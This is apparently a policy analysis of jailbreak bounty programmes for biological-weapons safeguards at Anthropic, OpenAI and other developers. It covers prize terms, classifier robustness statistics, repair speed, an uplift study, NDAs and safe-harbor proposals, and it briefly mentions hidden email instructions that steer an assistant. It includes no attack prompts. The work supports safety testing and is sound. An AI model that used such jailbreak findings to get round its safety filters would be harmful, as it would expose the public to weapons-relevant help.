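In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased version of the filters, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It brought back testers from 2024 and let others apply for an invitation. The round ended on 18 May, and on 22 May Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

The May round was part of Anthropic's preparation for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain CBRN weapons. ASL-3 corresponds roughly to OpenAI's High capability level. In the safeguards report, Anthropic wrote that its bounty and other red teaming had uncovered several jailbreaking methods, but didn't give the number. It said that most of them produced much worse answers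 than an unrestricted model would, though this varied, and that it had effective remedies for all of them.

Cunningham and colleagues later published figures that are probably from this round. They do not name it, but the model and the range of prizes match the May bounty. The four jailbreaks that got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to answer all eight questions took an average of 27 hours to find, according to the testers.

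#### How the bounty supports the argument

Anthropic makes much the same case for ASL-3 as OpenAI does for its safeguards. It is most worried about a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search, and it expects one to be available on no more than 10–20% of days.

OpenAI has published no comparable figure. Anthropic's is useful because outsiders can work out what it would mean in practice. Over a ten-week project, an attacker could expect a working public jailbreak on up to 7 to 14 days. That might be enough for an attacker who saved up questions, but not for one who needed an answer on a particular day. But the figure is a forecast, and the report doesn't record how long past jailbreaks kept working.

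Anthropic's bounty both tests how hard universal jailbreaks are to find and helps the company learn about them, as OpenAI argues its own bounties do. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and since May 2025 it has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media.

Anthropic uses the bounty to argue that private jailbreaks are unlikely to last, too. An attacker would have to find one well before all the bounty participants and others looking for jailbreaks did, and a seller would have to find buyers who would keep it secret instead of claiming the reward. As with OpenAI's bounty, the argument is more plausible for a simple jailbreak than for an obscure one.

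The report gives a range of $1,500 to $26,000 per jailbreak for Anthropic's bounty. At the top rate, a skilled tester who needed 50 hours would earn $520 an hour. Because the bounty competes with other buyers, Anthropic says it will compare its rewards with black-market prices. It also says it will track how many testers are active, and that it may pay more if either measure raises concern.

#### Speed of repair

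Anthropic tested its repair process on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming. It divided them by date, had a language model write variations on the older half, and trained new filters on the results. Attacks from the newer half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%. Training took less than an hour and evaluation another hour or two, although deploying a new filter could take days. The new filters also blocked more harmless questions. On one type of specialised test, which included advanced biology questions, false alarms rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

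Anthropic estimates that it can often complete a repair of this kind in one to ten days, but that a more fundamental weakness could take weeks or months to fix. By these estimates, some jailbreaks could keep working for as long as an attack takes, unless Anthropic adopted a more drastic measure in the meantime.

#### A test of one jailbreak's usefulness

Anthropic also tested whether one expert's jailbreak would help a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied the jailbreak for them.

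The third group did not do statistically significantly better than the first, while those using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both. This suggests that the jailbreak made the model's answers too poor to be of much use. With only eight people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do equally badly. Neither company's bounty includes such a test, so a participant can win by getting detailed answers whether or not a novice could use them.

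### Later filters and fewer successes

Anthropic kept offering bounties as it redesigned the filters. It first replaced the separate filters with a single one that checks each answer together with the question, which helps it detect harmful answers that look harmless on their own. This filter cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic put a cheaper one in front to select the conversations that needed the full check. Cunningham and colleagues call the latest version Constitutional Classifiers++. Its first check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes.

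| Filters | Model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks answering all eight questions with at least half the detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter for both | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Two stages | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | Not stated |
| Two stages with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

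For the third system, the paper reports only the result of a stricter test, which required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives. It is therefore unclear how many jailbreaks would have met the standard in the table.

About 1,736 hours of testing on the final version revealed one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The final version refused only 0.05% of production traffic, whereas Anthropic's 2024 results had depended on a huge number of refusals.

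The small counts make the improvement in robustness less certain than it looks. If the final filters had been no better than those on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. There would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none, and about a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. These figures treat attempts as independent, but one person's repeated attempts clearly aren't.

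For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, along with the marking lists. It paid a 5% bonus for each additional answer that contained at least 75% of the detail of an unrestricted one, which gave participants a reason to continue after meeting the minimum to pass. The later testers therefore had more help and better incentives, which makes the drop in successes more impressive.

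Anthropic's summary of the paper mentions only one universal jailbreak of the first-generation filters, probably the one from the public demonstration. It omits the four that testers found in the later version of those filters.

### The standing programme

Anthropic now runs the bounty continuously through HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak of the Constitutional Classifiers. Anyone can apply, and Anthropic reviews applications on a rolling basis.

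The programme covers only biological threats. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt", but in practice it judges a technique on a set of questions shown only to accepted participants. It pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, and it reserves the right to decide by its own criteria.

Participants get free access to a special copy of the latest and most advanced model, with its current filters, for authorised testing only. In earlier rounds, Anthropic gave out credits for its ordinary service. Cunningham and colleagues write that Anthropic changed this partly to prevent misuse. When they count attempts, they leave out users whose requests the filters rarely blocked, since some may have joined for the free access.

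Every participant signs a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They may not reveal the questions, the design of the filters or who else takes part. Anthropic may keep, share and publish everything participants submit.

### Claude Fable 5 and the 2026 changes

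Anthropic ran another bounty before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 passes conversations in sensitive areas such as biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. SecurityWeek reports that bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. This total is roughly a third of the low estimate for 2024. Winners of the public demonstration needed 50 hours on average, and 1,000 hours would let only about twenty people spend that long.

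After the launch, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to Kovacs, also writing for SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined the examples itself and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The dispute illustrates why a fixed set of questions is useful, since without one the two sides can disagree about whether there was a jailbreak.

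The larger change in 2026 concerned hacking. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that Fable 5's safeguards keep attackers from gaining this advantage. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. It also proposed a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, which Quartz (2026) reports it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it works, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to discover.

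Breadth is only one of those four measures, whereas the bio bounties depend almost entirely on it. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the draft counts a cyber jailbreak as severe only if it goes beyond what is already widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or money needed for a harmful task. If a biology bounty used the same rule, the prize would depend more on which questions a jailbreak answered than on how many. Anthropic developed the scale for cybersecurity and has not announced plans to use it for the biology programme.

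Anthropic promises access to its latest and most advanced model under that programme, so later releases such as Claude Opus 5 should be in scope without a new announcement. Anthropic does not appear to have published bounty results for Opus 5.

### How the two companies compare

OpenAI's first bounty closely resembled Anthropic's. Both companies asked for one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions, let people apply, and kept the questions from applicants. OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. Anthropic had offered the same amount in February 2025 for clearing all eight levels without a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes Anthropic's prize as one for passing the levels "with different jailbreaks".

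Both companies later cut the number of questions, Anthropic from ten to eight and OpenAI from ten to five. They also narrowed the subject to biology and ended up with a permanent private programme under an NDA. OpenAI now offers a $50,000 prize, compared with Anthropic's maximum of $35,000.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties differ in what counts as success. Anthropic accepts a strategy whose wording changes from question to question, whereas OpenAI's 2025 terms seem to require a fixed prompt. Anthropic's participants also have to get past its filters, but the company tests separately whether its slower background monitoring detects them. OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty has a rule against triggering moderation, so a participant who is detected might lose the prize.

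Anthropic's bounties have also included payments for partial success. Its 2024 testers earned about $92,000, although none fully succeeded. OpenAI awards money for partial success at its discretion and has published no scale for these awards. This difference could matter more than the gap between the top prizes to someone choosing between the two programmes.

In 2024 and May 2025, Anthropic tested its filters before release, when it could still change them without exposing the public to a known weakness. OpenAI relied on other testers before release and opened its bounties afterwards. A bounty after release better tests the product people use, but attackers could already be using any jailbreak a participant finds.

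The companies differ most clearly in what they have published. Anthropic has released its pass mark, the number of active participants in 2024, estimated hours, payments and the distribution of partial results. It also announced that its public demonstration had produced a universal jailbreak, and named the winners. OpenAI has published none of this for its bio bounties. Anthropic reported this information without releasing the questions, so the need to keep dangerous material secret cannot fully explain why OpenAI has not done the same.

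Anthropic's bounties produced no universal jailbreak of either the 2024 prototype or the latest filters. Only the published refusal rates show how different those two achievements were.

Anthropic has become less open since it made the bounty permanent. For the rounds after February 2025, it has published attempts and vulnerabilities but not the number of participants or the total paid. It does not appear to have released running results for the standing programme, or a record of how long each reported jailbreak went unfixed. It judges submissions by its own criteria and, like OpenAI, has announced no way to appeal. Participants cannot publish a jailbreak without permission, so outsiders depend on Anthropic to report its own failures.

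## Jailbreak bounties at Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Of these five companies, only Amazon appears to offer money for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, and it does so through a private bounty. Google and Microsoft run public bounties for their AI products but exclude jailbreaks. Meta and xAI did the same, according to somewhat older evidence.

### Google

Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products in October 2023. In the first year it received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to make a change, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. That was close to the rate for its other bounties, so at least some AI flaws are well suited to an ordinary bounty. These flaws tend to involve attacks on other people. For example, Google will pay for a report of a hidden instruction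 in an email that makes an AI assistant change something in the reader's account.

In October 2025, Google moved these rewards into a new AI Vulnerability Reward Program. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a top reward of $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Google Search or the Gemini app. An outstanding report can earn up to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

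The programme pays nothing for jailbreaks. Google told researchers that it did not consider a bounty "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until the change, had already excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session and harmful answers that anyone could find online. Those rules made no exception for biological weapons, and SecurityWeek mentions none in the new rules. As of October 2026, Google does not appear to have opened a separate bounty for jailbreaks.

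Google instead asks people to report jailbreaks through each product's feedback function. Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explain in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that this function records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to work out what went wrong and retrain the model.

In late 2024 Google planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to find a way to rate their impact and tell them apart. It did not promise to add jailbreaks to the bounty, and a year later the new programme still excluded them.

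Google gives researchers much more freedom to publish than OpenAI or Anthropic does. Its stated position is "We buy bugs, not silence". It asks for reasonable notice, and anyone who wants a reward must give it time to fix the flaw before publishing, but it does not otherwise try to control what researchers disclose.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of Copilot, its AI assistant, and pays $250 to $30,000. The highest rewards are for conventional software flaws, such as one that lets an attacker run code on Microsoft's systems. Manipulating the model's responses can earn at most $8,000, and only if the manipulation has a security impact.

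To qualify, a flaw needs a severity rating of moderate, important or critical. Under its classification for AI systems, Microsoft decides only whether harmful content is in scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". A jailbreak that got Copilot to give detailed help with a biological weapon would therefore have no rating on which to base a reward. Microsoft could still make an exception, since it reviews submissions case by case and writes that excluded issues "typically" earn nothing. Its separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, has similar exclusions.

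Microsoft has a category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content. It covers AI-generated content about harmful uses that contains information "not readily available publicly". Microsoft also considers how deep the answer goes and how the user obtained it when deciding whether to investigate. An answer that repeats a textbook would probably fall outside the category.

Researchers report such an answer through the same portal as a software flaw and label it "AI derived harm". Microsoft welcomes these reports and uses them to develop its standards. It does not give harmful content a severity rating "at this stage", so it may start doing so later. The Copilot rules, last revised in April 2026, offer no prize for a universal jailbreak and apply Microsoft's coordinated disclosure policy to bounty reports.

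If a jailbreak in Copilot comes from a flaw in an OpenAI model, Microsoft tells researchers to report it directly to OpenAI. But OpenAI rewards jailbreaks only in private bounties, so a researcher outside them could not expect to be paid.

### Amazon

In November 2025, Amazon announced a private bounty for its Nova models and some of its AI applications, with rewards of $200 to $25,000. The maximum matched OpenAI's main prize at the time. Amazon started with a live event in Austin for professional security researchers and university teams from its Nova AI Challenge, and planned to invite more people in early 2026. CyberScoop's *Amazon rolls out AI bug bounty program* also describes access as limited to selected researchers and academic teams.

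Amazon asks participants to look for ways a model might unintentionally assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear events. A jailbreak that got such help would seem to qualify under that heading. Amazon separately lists "jailbreaks with security impact", but that phrase on its own could exclude a biological jailbreak, because a dangerous answer on the attacker's own screen doesn't compromise anyone else's account.

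Amazon's announcement does not require a jailbreak to be universal, so one dangerous answer might earn an award. Amazon has not explained which findings earn $200 and which earn $25,000. The announcement also does not mention a fixed question set or specify what participants may publish. They may get fuller rules with their invitation.

Amazon has reported more than 30 confirmed findings in AI applications and over $55,000 in rewards from its older public bounty, or roughly $1,800 per finding. People outside the private programme can still report security problems in AI applications through the public bounty. As of October 2026, Amazon does not appear to have published results from the private bounty, so it is unclear whether it has paid anyone for a biological jailbreak.

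### Meta and xAI

*Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, describes Meta's bounties as limited to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data. A biological jailbreak would therefore not have qualified as of July 2025. This evidence is thin and more than a year old, and Meta may have changed its rules since then.

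xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a public bounty on HackerOne for security flaws. xAI describes it in a contact file for security researchers that was valid until 7 June 2026, with rewards of $250 to $20,000. Every report must demonstrate a security impact, and flaws that affect only the person exploiting them are out of scope.

The file gives a separate email address for reporting jailbreaks to xAI's safety team and mentions no reward for these reports. On that evidence, xAI had no jailbreak bounty in June 2026. The file doesn't include a reason for the separate address, special terms for biological content, or rules on what researchers may publish after reporting a jailbreak.

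### Reasons for excluding jailbreaks, and for paying

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its software bounty because it cannot fix them one at a time. Google's 2024 post gives three more specific reasons, which are convincing for jailbreaks in general but less so for the universal jailbreaks that the bio bounties pay for.

The first reason is that a jailbreak usually affects only the attacker's own session, so Google finds it hard to assess the effect on users. This is a good reason not to pay for jailbreaks that produce merely offensive text. But the victims of a biological weapon may never have used the product, so a severity scale that counted only affected accounts would give a working weapon protocol a score of zero.

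Google also finds it hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because it rewards only the first person to report a flaw. OpenAI largely avoided this problem in 2025 by reserving its main prize for the first universal jailbreak. Anthropic pays for each new universal jailbreak, so it has to decide what counts as new.

Finally, Google points out that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and fixing them all may be impossible. A company that paid for every narrow jailbreak could keep paying for years without making its product much safer. But a company can still learn from a jailbreak it can't permanently fix, such as how long a skilled person took to find it.

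When Google's staff cannot reproduce a reported jailbreak, they don't know whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake, or the jailbreak works only about once in a hundred tries. In the last case, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work. A prize for getting answers to a whole set of questions removes most of this work, because such an unreliable prompt would almost never succeed on all of them.

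The problem of missing details about the model and the conversation can also be solved. Microsoft asks bounty participants to include the conversation's ID in their reports, which Copilot users can get by typing a short command. A private bounty can make collecting these details easier, because the company chooses the product and can give participants a dedicated platform.

The case for paying is that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on their biology safeguards when they decide to release some of their models. A universal jailbreak of those safeguards is therefore more serious than a prompt that gets a model to write a rude poem, because it bears on whether the model should be available at all.

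Anthropic gives four purposes for its programme: to find universal jailbreaks in released systems with ASL-3 protections, to keep assessing its safeguards, to test whether its monitoring detects attacks, and to give people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. None of these requires Anthropic to have a single, definite fix for each jailbreak. A report could reveal a gap in the monitoring, for instance, even if retraining the model would take months.

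A company can therefore reasonably exclude jailbreaks from its general bounty and still pay for a few of them through a separate one, as OpenAI does. Google's and Microsoft's reasons support the general exclusion, but they are much weaker arguments against a separate bounty with a narrow subject and a fixed set of questions, especially if a company relies on similar safeguards for its own releases.

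Companies can get outsiders to look for jailbreaks without a public bounty. Google planned to use grants, and in December 2024 OpenAI let safety researchers apply for early access to its models without announcing any payment, according to the Future of Life Institute. Companies can also hire red teamers or run invitation-only bounties without telling the public. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI advertise no prize, but some of them may still pay for this kind of testing.

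### Bounties run by other organisations

Researchers can sometimes earn a bounty from a third party when a developer offers none. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, the rules of a bounty that covers models from different companies, lists $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's safety guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its learned parameters. OpenAI's $50,000 prize is at least fifty times what 0DIN offers for a guardrail jailbreak, but OpenAI requires a jailbreak that works on a whole set of biology questions, and 0DIN does not.

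Gray Swan, whose participants attacked GPT-5 before its release, relaunched its public contest in October 2026 with a focus on AI agents. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. This is the total for the contest, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's or Anthropic's prize for a single jailbreak.

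### The terms side by side

The table gives the latest terms found for each developer as of October 2026. For companies that exclude jailbreaks, it shows what their AI or security bounty pays for instead.

| Developer | Access | Target | Winning rule | Top prize | Disclosure | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Application | Biology safeguards, starting with GPT-5.6 | Universal jailbreak that defeats a predefined challenge | $50,000 | NDA | None found for the bio bounties |
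| Anthropic | Application | Biology safeguards on its latest model | New universal jailbreak, judged on a private question set | $35,000 | NDA; permission needed even after a fix | Detailed for some earlier rounds; none found for the standing programme |
| Google (October 2025) | Public | Security and abuse flaws in AI products | Jailbreaks excluded | None for jailbreaks; up to $30,000 for other flaws | Allowed after reasonable notice | Over $430,000 paid for AI flaws by October 2025 |
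| Microsoft (April 2026) | Public | Security flaws in Copilot | Jailbreak content typically excluded | None for jailbreaks; normally up to $30,000 for other flaws | Coordinated with Microsoft | None found for jailbreaks |
| Amazon (November 2025) | Invitation | Nova models and some AI applications | Jailbreaks with security impact, or help with weapons; universality not mentioned | $25,000 | Not stated | None found for the private bounty |
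| Meta (July 2025) | Not stated | Privacy and security flaws | Outside the reported scope | None found for jailbreaks | Not stated | None found for jailbreaks |
| xAI (valid to June 2026) | Public | Security flaws | Jailbreaks go to the safety team | None found for jailbreaks; up to $20,000 for other flaws | Not stated | None found for jailbreaks |

All three companies that offer money for biological jailbreaks choose who may take part, and the bounties open to everyone exclude jailbreaks. The prizes don't show whose safeguards are strongest, because the companies test different products with different filters, and outsiders can't compare the questions. The rules for winning also differ. Amazon might reward a single answer, while OpenAI and Anthropic reserve their top prizes for universal jailbreaks.

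## What the prize money and the secrecy encourage

OpenAI's prize is large for a single finding, but most people who compete for it will probably earn nothing. In its first three bounties, OpenAI promised money only to whoever first cleared the whole question set, and any other award was at its discretion.

### What a participant can expect to earn

A hypothetical researcher plans to spend 200 hours on the bounty and thinks she has a 5% chance of being the first to win. At the original prize of $25,000, her expected payment is 0.05 × $25,000 = $1,250, or $6.25 an hour. At $50,000, it is $12.50 an hour. Both figures depend heavily on how she rates her chances.

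| Chance of winning | Expected payment at $25,000 | Per hour at $25,000 | Per hour at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $250 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| 5% | $1,250 | $6.25 | $12.50 |
| 20% | $5,000 | $25 | $50 |
| 50% | $12,500 | $62.50 | $125 |

She would have needed a 40% chance of winning the old prize to expect $50 an hour, and she still needs a 20% chance of winning the new one. So the money alone is a good reason to take part only for someone who is unusually confident or works much faster than she does.

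Smaller awards could change this more than the size of the main prize does. A 50% chance of a $2,500 award for a partial win would add $1,250 to her expected payment, as much as doubling the $25,000 prize added. But OpenAI has published no scale for partial wins, so a cautious researcher would count them as zero. OpenAI may have a financial reason for leaving these awards vague. Doubling the main prize costs at most $25,000 because only one person can win it, but fifty participants with the same chance of a partial award would collect $62,500 on average.

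Her chance of being first also depends on how many rivals she has. Suppose n participants work equally fast, and each independently has a chance q of finding a universal jailbreak. Each participant's chance of being first is then:

(1 − (1 − q)^n) / n

If each participant has a 20% chance of succeeding, a researcher's chance of winning is 20% if she is the only participant, 8.9% if there are ten and 2% if there are fifty. At the old prize, her expected pay for 200 hours of work falls from $25 an hour to about $11 and then to $2.50. OpenAI gains from a larger group because the chance that somebody succeeds rises from 20% with one participant to 89% with ten, but each participant has less reason to keep going. Researchers can't do this calculation properly because OpenAI doesn't publish the number of participants.

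### The second jailbreak

Reserving the full prize for the first winner creates the wrong incentive once somebody has won. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak a week after a rival, and hers exploits a different weakness, OpenAI could fix the rival's and leave hers working. Her report would therefore be about as useful to OpenAI's safety work as the first, but under the 2025 terms she could receive only a discretionary award. She might have stopped looking if OpenAI had told her about the earlier win, just when it needed people to test the repaired system. Otherwise, she would have spent the week trying to win a prize that had already been awarded.

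Paying for every new jailbreak would solve this, and OpenAI's July 2026 wording may mean that it now does.

The rule also discourages people on different teams from helping each other. Before GPT-5's release, the biologists OpenAI hired shared their discoveries in a chat channel, but a bounty participant who shared one with a rival could lose $25,000.

### Whether a bigger prize attracts better people

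Evidence from software suggests that higher rewards can bring in more high-quality reports. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied Google's main bounty after Google raised its highest reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. The number of bugs from reports that Google's reviewers considered exceptional rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month, while the average payment for them rose by 157%. The number of bugs rated high or critical in severity rose less, by 55%, although the average payment for them more than tripled.

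The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of newcomers found more bugs than earlier ones had. Wang and colleagues at Google Research think that most participants report bugs they come across by chance and care little about the exact reward, while a minority treat bug hunting as a major source of income. They warn that other events may have contributed to the rise. However, two Google bounties that kept their old rewards showed no significant change.

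If jailbreak hunters behave similarly, OpenAI's doubled prize will attract a few more skilled people rather than a crowd. That would suit a search for something rare. But Google pays for each valid bug, and the researchers looking for them can be confident there are more to find. The paper also cites an experiment with online workers in which higher pay was effective if they believed more effort would improve the result. Someone looking for a universal jailbreak can't be sure more effort will help, because there may not be one she can find.

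### Who gets in

The best reason to vet participants is that anyone who succeeds gets detailed answers to dangerous questions. Even an unsuccessful participant learns which questions OpenAI considers worth protecting. A single malicious participant could therefore do serious damage, which isn't true of most software bounties.

Vetting also limits how many reports staff have to read. Wang and colleagues describe how poor reports written with AI tools overloaded reviewers of software bounties in 2025. A similar overload would be particularly expensive here if OpenAI needed biologists to judge the answers.

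The drawback of vetting is that it may exclude people who could win. The evidence on who finds jailbreaks is indirect, but it doesn't suggest a small, easily recognised group. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many jailbreaks and related weaknesses that outside researchers, a lot of them academics, found in released models. Those researchers have publications to show a selection panel, which a talented amateur lacks. Anthropic's invited round produced no universal jailbreak, but a later round open to anyone did, although its target was probably easier.

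Google's productive newcomers fit either view, because they had no history in the programme but may have had long records elsewhere that would have persuaded a careful panel to admit them. Choosing people by their record also makes it more likely that they know the same techniques and try the same ideas.

Selection may also be unfair. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers have "a strong impression" that knowing OpenAI's employees helps people get into its access programmes, and applicants without connections may never hear back. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, which they acknowledge are a skewed sample and which predate the bio bounties. Still, OpenAI has published nothing about its selection that would let an outsider check whether connections help. OpenAI has similar discretion over its wider network of outside red teamers, according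 to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. It picks the members and decides who gets which work, and some members may do as little as five to ten hours a year.

Longpre and colleagues propose that developers let universities, government bodies or non-profits decide who may test, and hold those organisations responsible for any misuse. This would keep the vetting while making it harder for a company to favour friendly testers. They recognise that it would work less well if the company could choose only partners that rarely criticise it.

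### Testing without an invitation

A researcher whom OpenAI rejects has few other places to sell a jailbreak. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. Eleven took a position on jailbreaks, and only three of those accepted reports of them.

She also risks her account if she tests anyway. Longpre and colleagues know of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic and two other developers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening such bans. People who would report what they found may therefore hold back, while someone planning harm has already accepted the risk.

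The 2024 proposal by Longpre and colleagues includes a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under the technical one, it would also try not to suspend their accounts, and would reinstate them after a transparent appeal if it had penalised them by mistake. Longpre and colleagues want someone other than the company to make the final decision on what counts as good faith.

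After reading an early draft of the paper that made this criticism, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although according to the paper it remained unclear what that covered. The change was useful to testers who feared a lawsuit, but a tester can lose her account without being sued.

In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can adopt. Those that do so treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and support researchers whom third parties pursue. They also grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, but it is unclear from the announcement whether testers keep their accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic had not answered CyberScoop's request for comment when it published its story about the framework. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues studied,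 67% of those that mentioned AI had a safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of the rest.

Biology is probably the hardest field for a technical safe harbor. An honest tester and an attacker send much the same messages, and by the time an appeal showed which one a user was, the model might already have given out dangerous help. OpenAI avoids this problem in the bounty by reviewing people before it admits them, so it could promise accepted participants that it won't ban them for authorised testing. Extending that promise to everyone who says they are a researcher would be much riskier.

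### What the NDA protects

OpenAI's NDA covers answers, prompts and findings, but they are not equally dangerous to publish. A detailed answer about growing a pathogen is just as dangerous after OpenAI has fixed the jailbreak, so there is no good time to publish it. A prompt is most dangerous before the fix, but it may still help an attacker afterwards if a reworded version works or if another company's model has the same weakness. Knowing how many people won would be almost no help to an attacker, especially since OpenAI has acknowledged that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

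Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that many jailbreaks are posted on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, partly because researchers don't know where to report them. A bounty participant under an NDA knows where to send her jailbreak and has a reason not to post it.

An academic normally publishes a paper about a discovery, and the paper may be worth more to her career than the prize. The NDA prevents her from publishing her method, so the expected $6.25 or $12.50 an hour has to make up for the lost credit as well as her time. This probably makes the bounty less attractive to academics than to professional bug hunters, who are used to being paid for confidential reports.

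The public loses a way of checking OpenAI's claims. OpenAI can publish favourable results and withhold unfavourable ones, and participants who know that its account is incomplete can't correct it. They would also find it hard to complain publicly about how OpenAI judged their work, because the NDA covers their communications with the company. A lack of public complaints would therefore be weak evidence that the terms are fair.

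Other developers may also miss a warning. If the researcher finds that her prompt works on a rival's model too, OpenAI's terms appear to stop her from telling the rival, whose users then depend on OpenAI to pass the warning on. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when their models could plausibly have the same flaw. This is the most serious objection to the NDA, because secrecy could leave a dangerous jailbreak working for longer.

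### Middle courses

A company can keep hazardous material secret and still disclose more than OpenAI does.

Delayed disclosure is normal in software. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed rules that would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing it would be illegal. In its disclosure policy for security flaws, which CyberScoop quotes, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but its jailbreak bounty is stricter.

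A fixed 90-day limit would be risky for a universal jailbreak, since the company might still be retraining the model when the time ran out. It would be safer to start the 90 days after the company had fixed the weakness and outside testers had failed to exploit it again. Even then, the researcher might publish only a general account of her method, without the prompt or the answers. That would give her some credit, though less than a full paper would.

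**Publishing totals without details** would be easier. OpenAI could state how many people it admitted, how many hours they worked, how many full and partial wins it accepted, and how long each repair took. Google has long published such figures. In 2023 it paid bounties to 632 researchers from 68 countries, as Wang and colleagues note. OpenAI could also announce a win with little risk once it had repaired the jailbreak. Totals would let outsiders tell a serious test from a token one, though they would not prove that OpenAI had judged the submissions fairly.

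**A report to an independent body** would give someone outside the company a chance to check the judging. The paper *FLARE-AI* introduces an open-source reporting system of the same name. A researcher fills in one form and can send it to several developers, vulnerability coordinators such as CERT, and public databases. Following a 2025 paper on flaw disclosure led by Longpre, the system accepts all kinds of flaws, so a jailbreak would be in scope. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including two from OpenAI, and surveyed twelve existing reporting systems. Only three of those systems let people report anonymously, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

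A biological jailbreak shouldn't go to dozens of recipients, because any of them could leak it. The paper warns that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Its form doesn't accept child sexual abuse material, because merely possessing it can be illegal, and instead tells the user which authorities to contact. OpenAI could similarly let participants report a biological jailbreak to a government tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which already receives confidential information about OpenAI's safeguards. Other developers would only need to know that the weakness existed and whom to ask about it.

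The law doesn't clearly require any of this. The EU's AI Act provides for incident reports on high-risk systems, but a jailbreak found by an authorised tester would probably not count as an incident, because it has harmed nobody. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code that helps developers meet the Act's safety duties for general-purpose models.

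### Whether an attacker would find the same things

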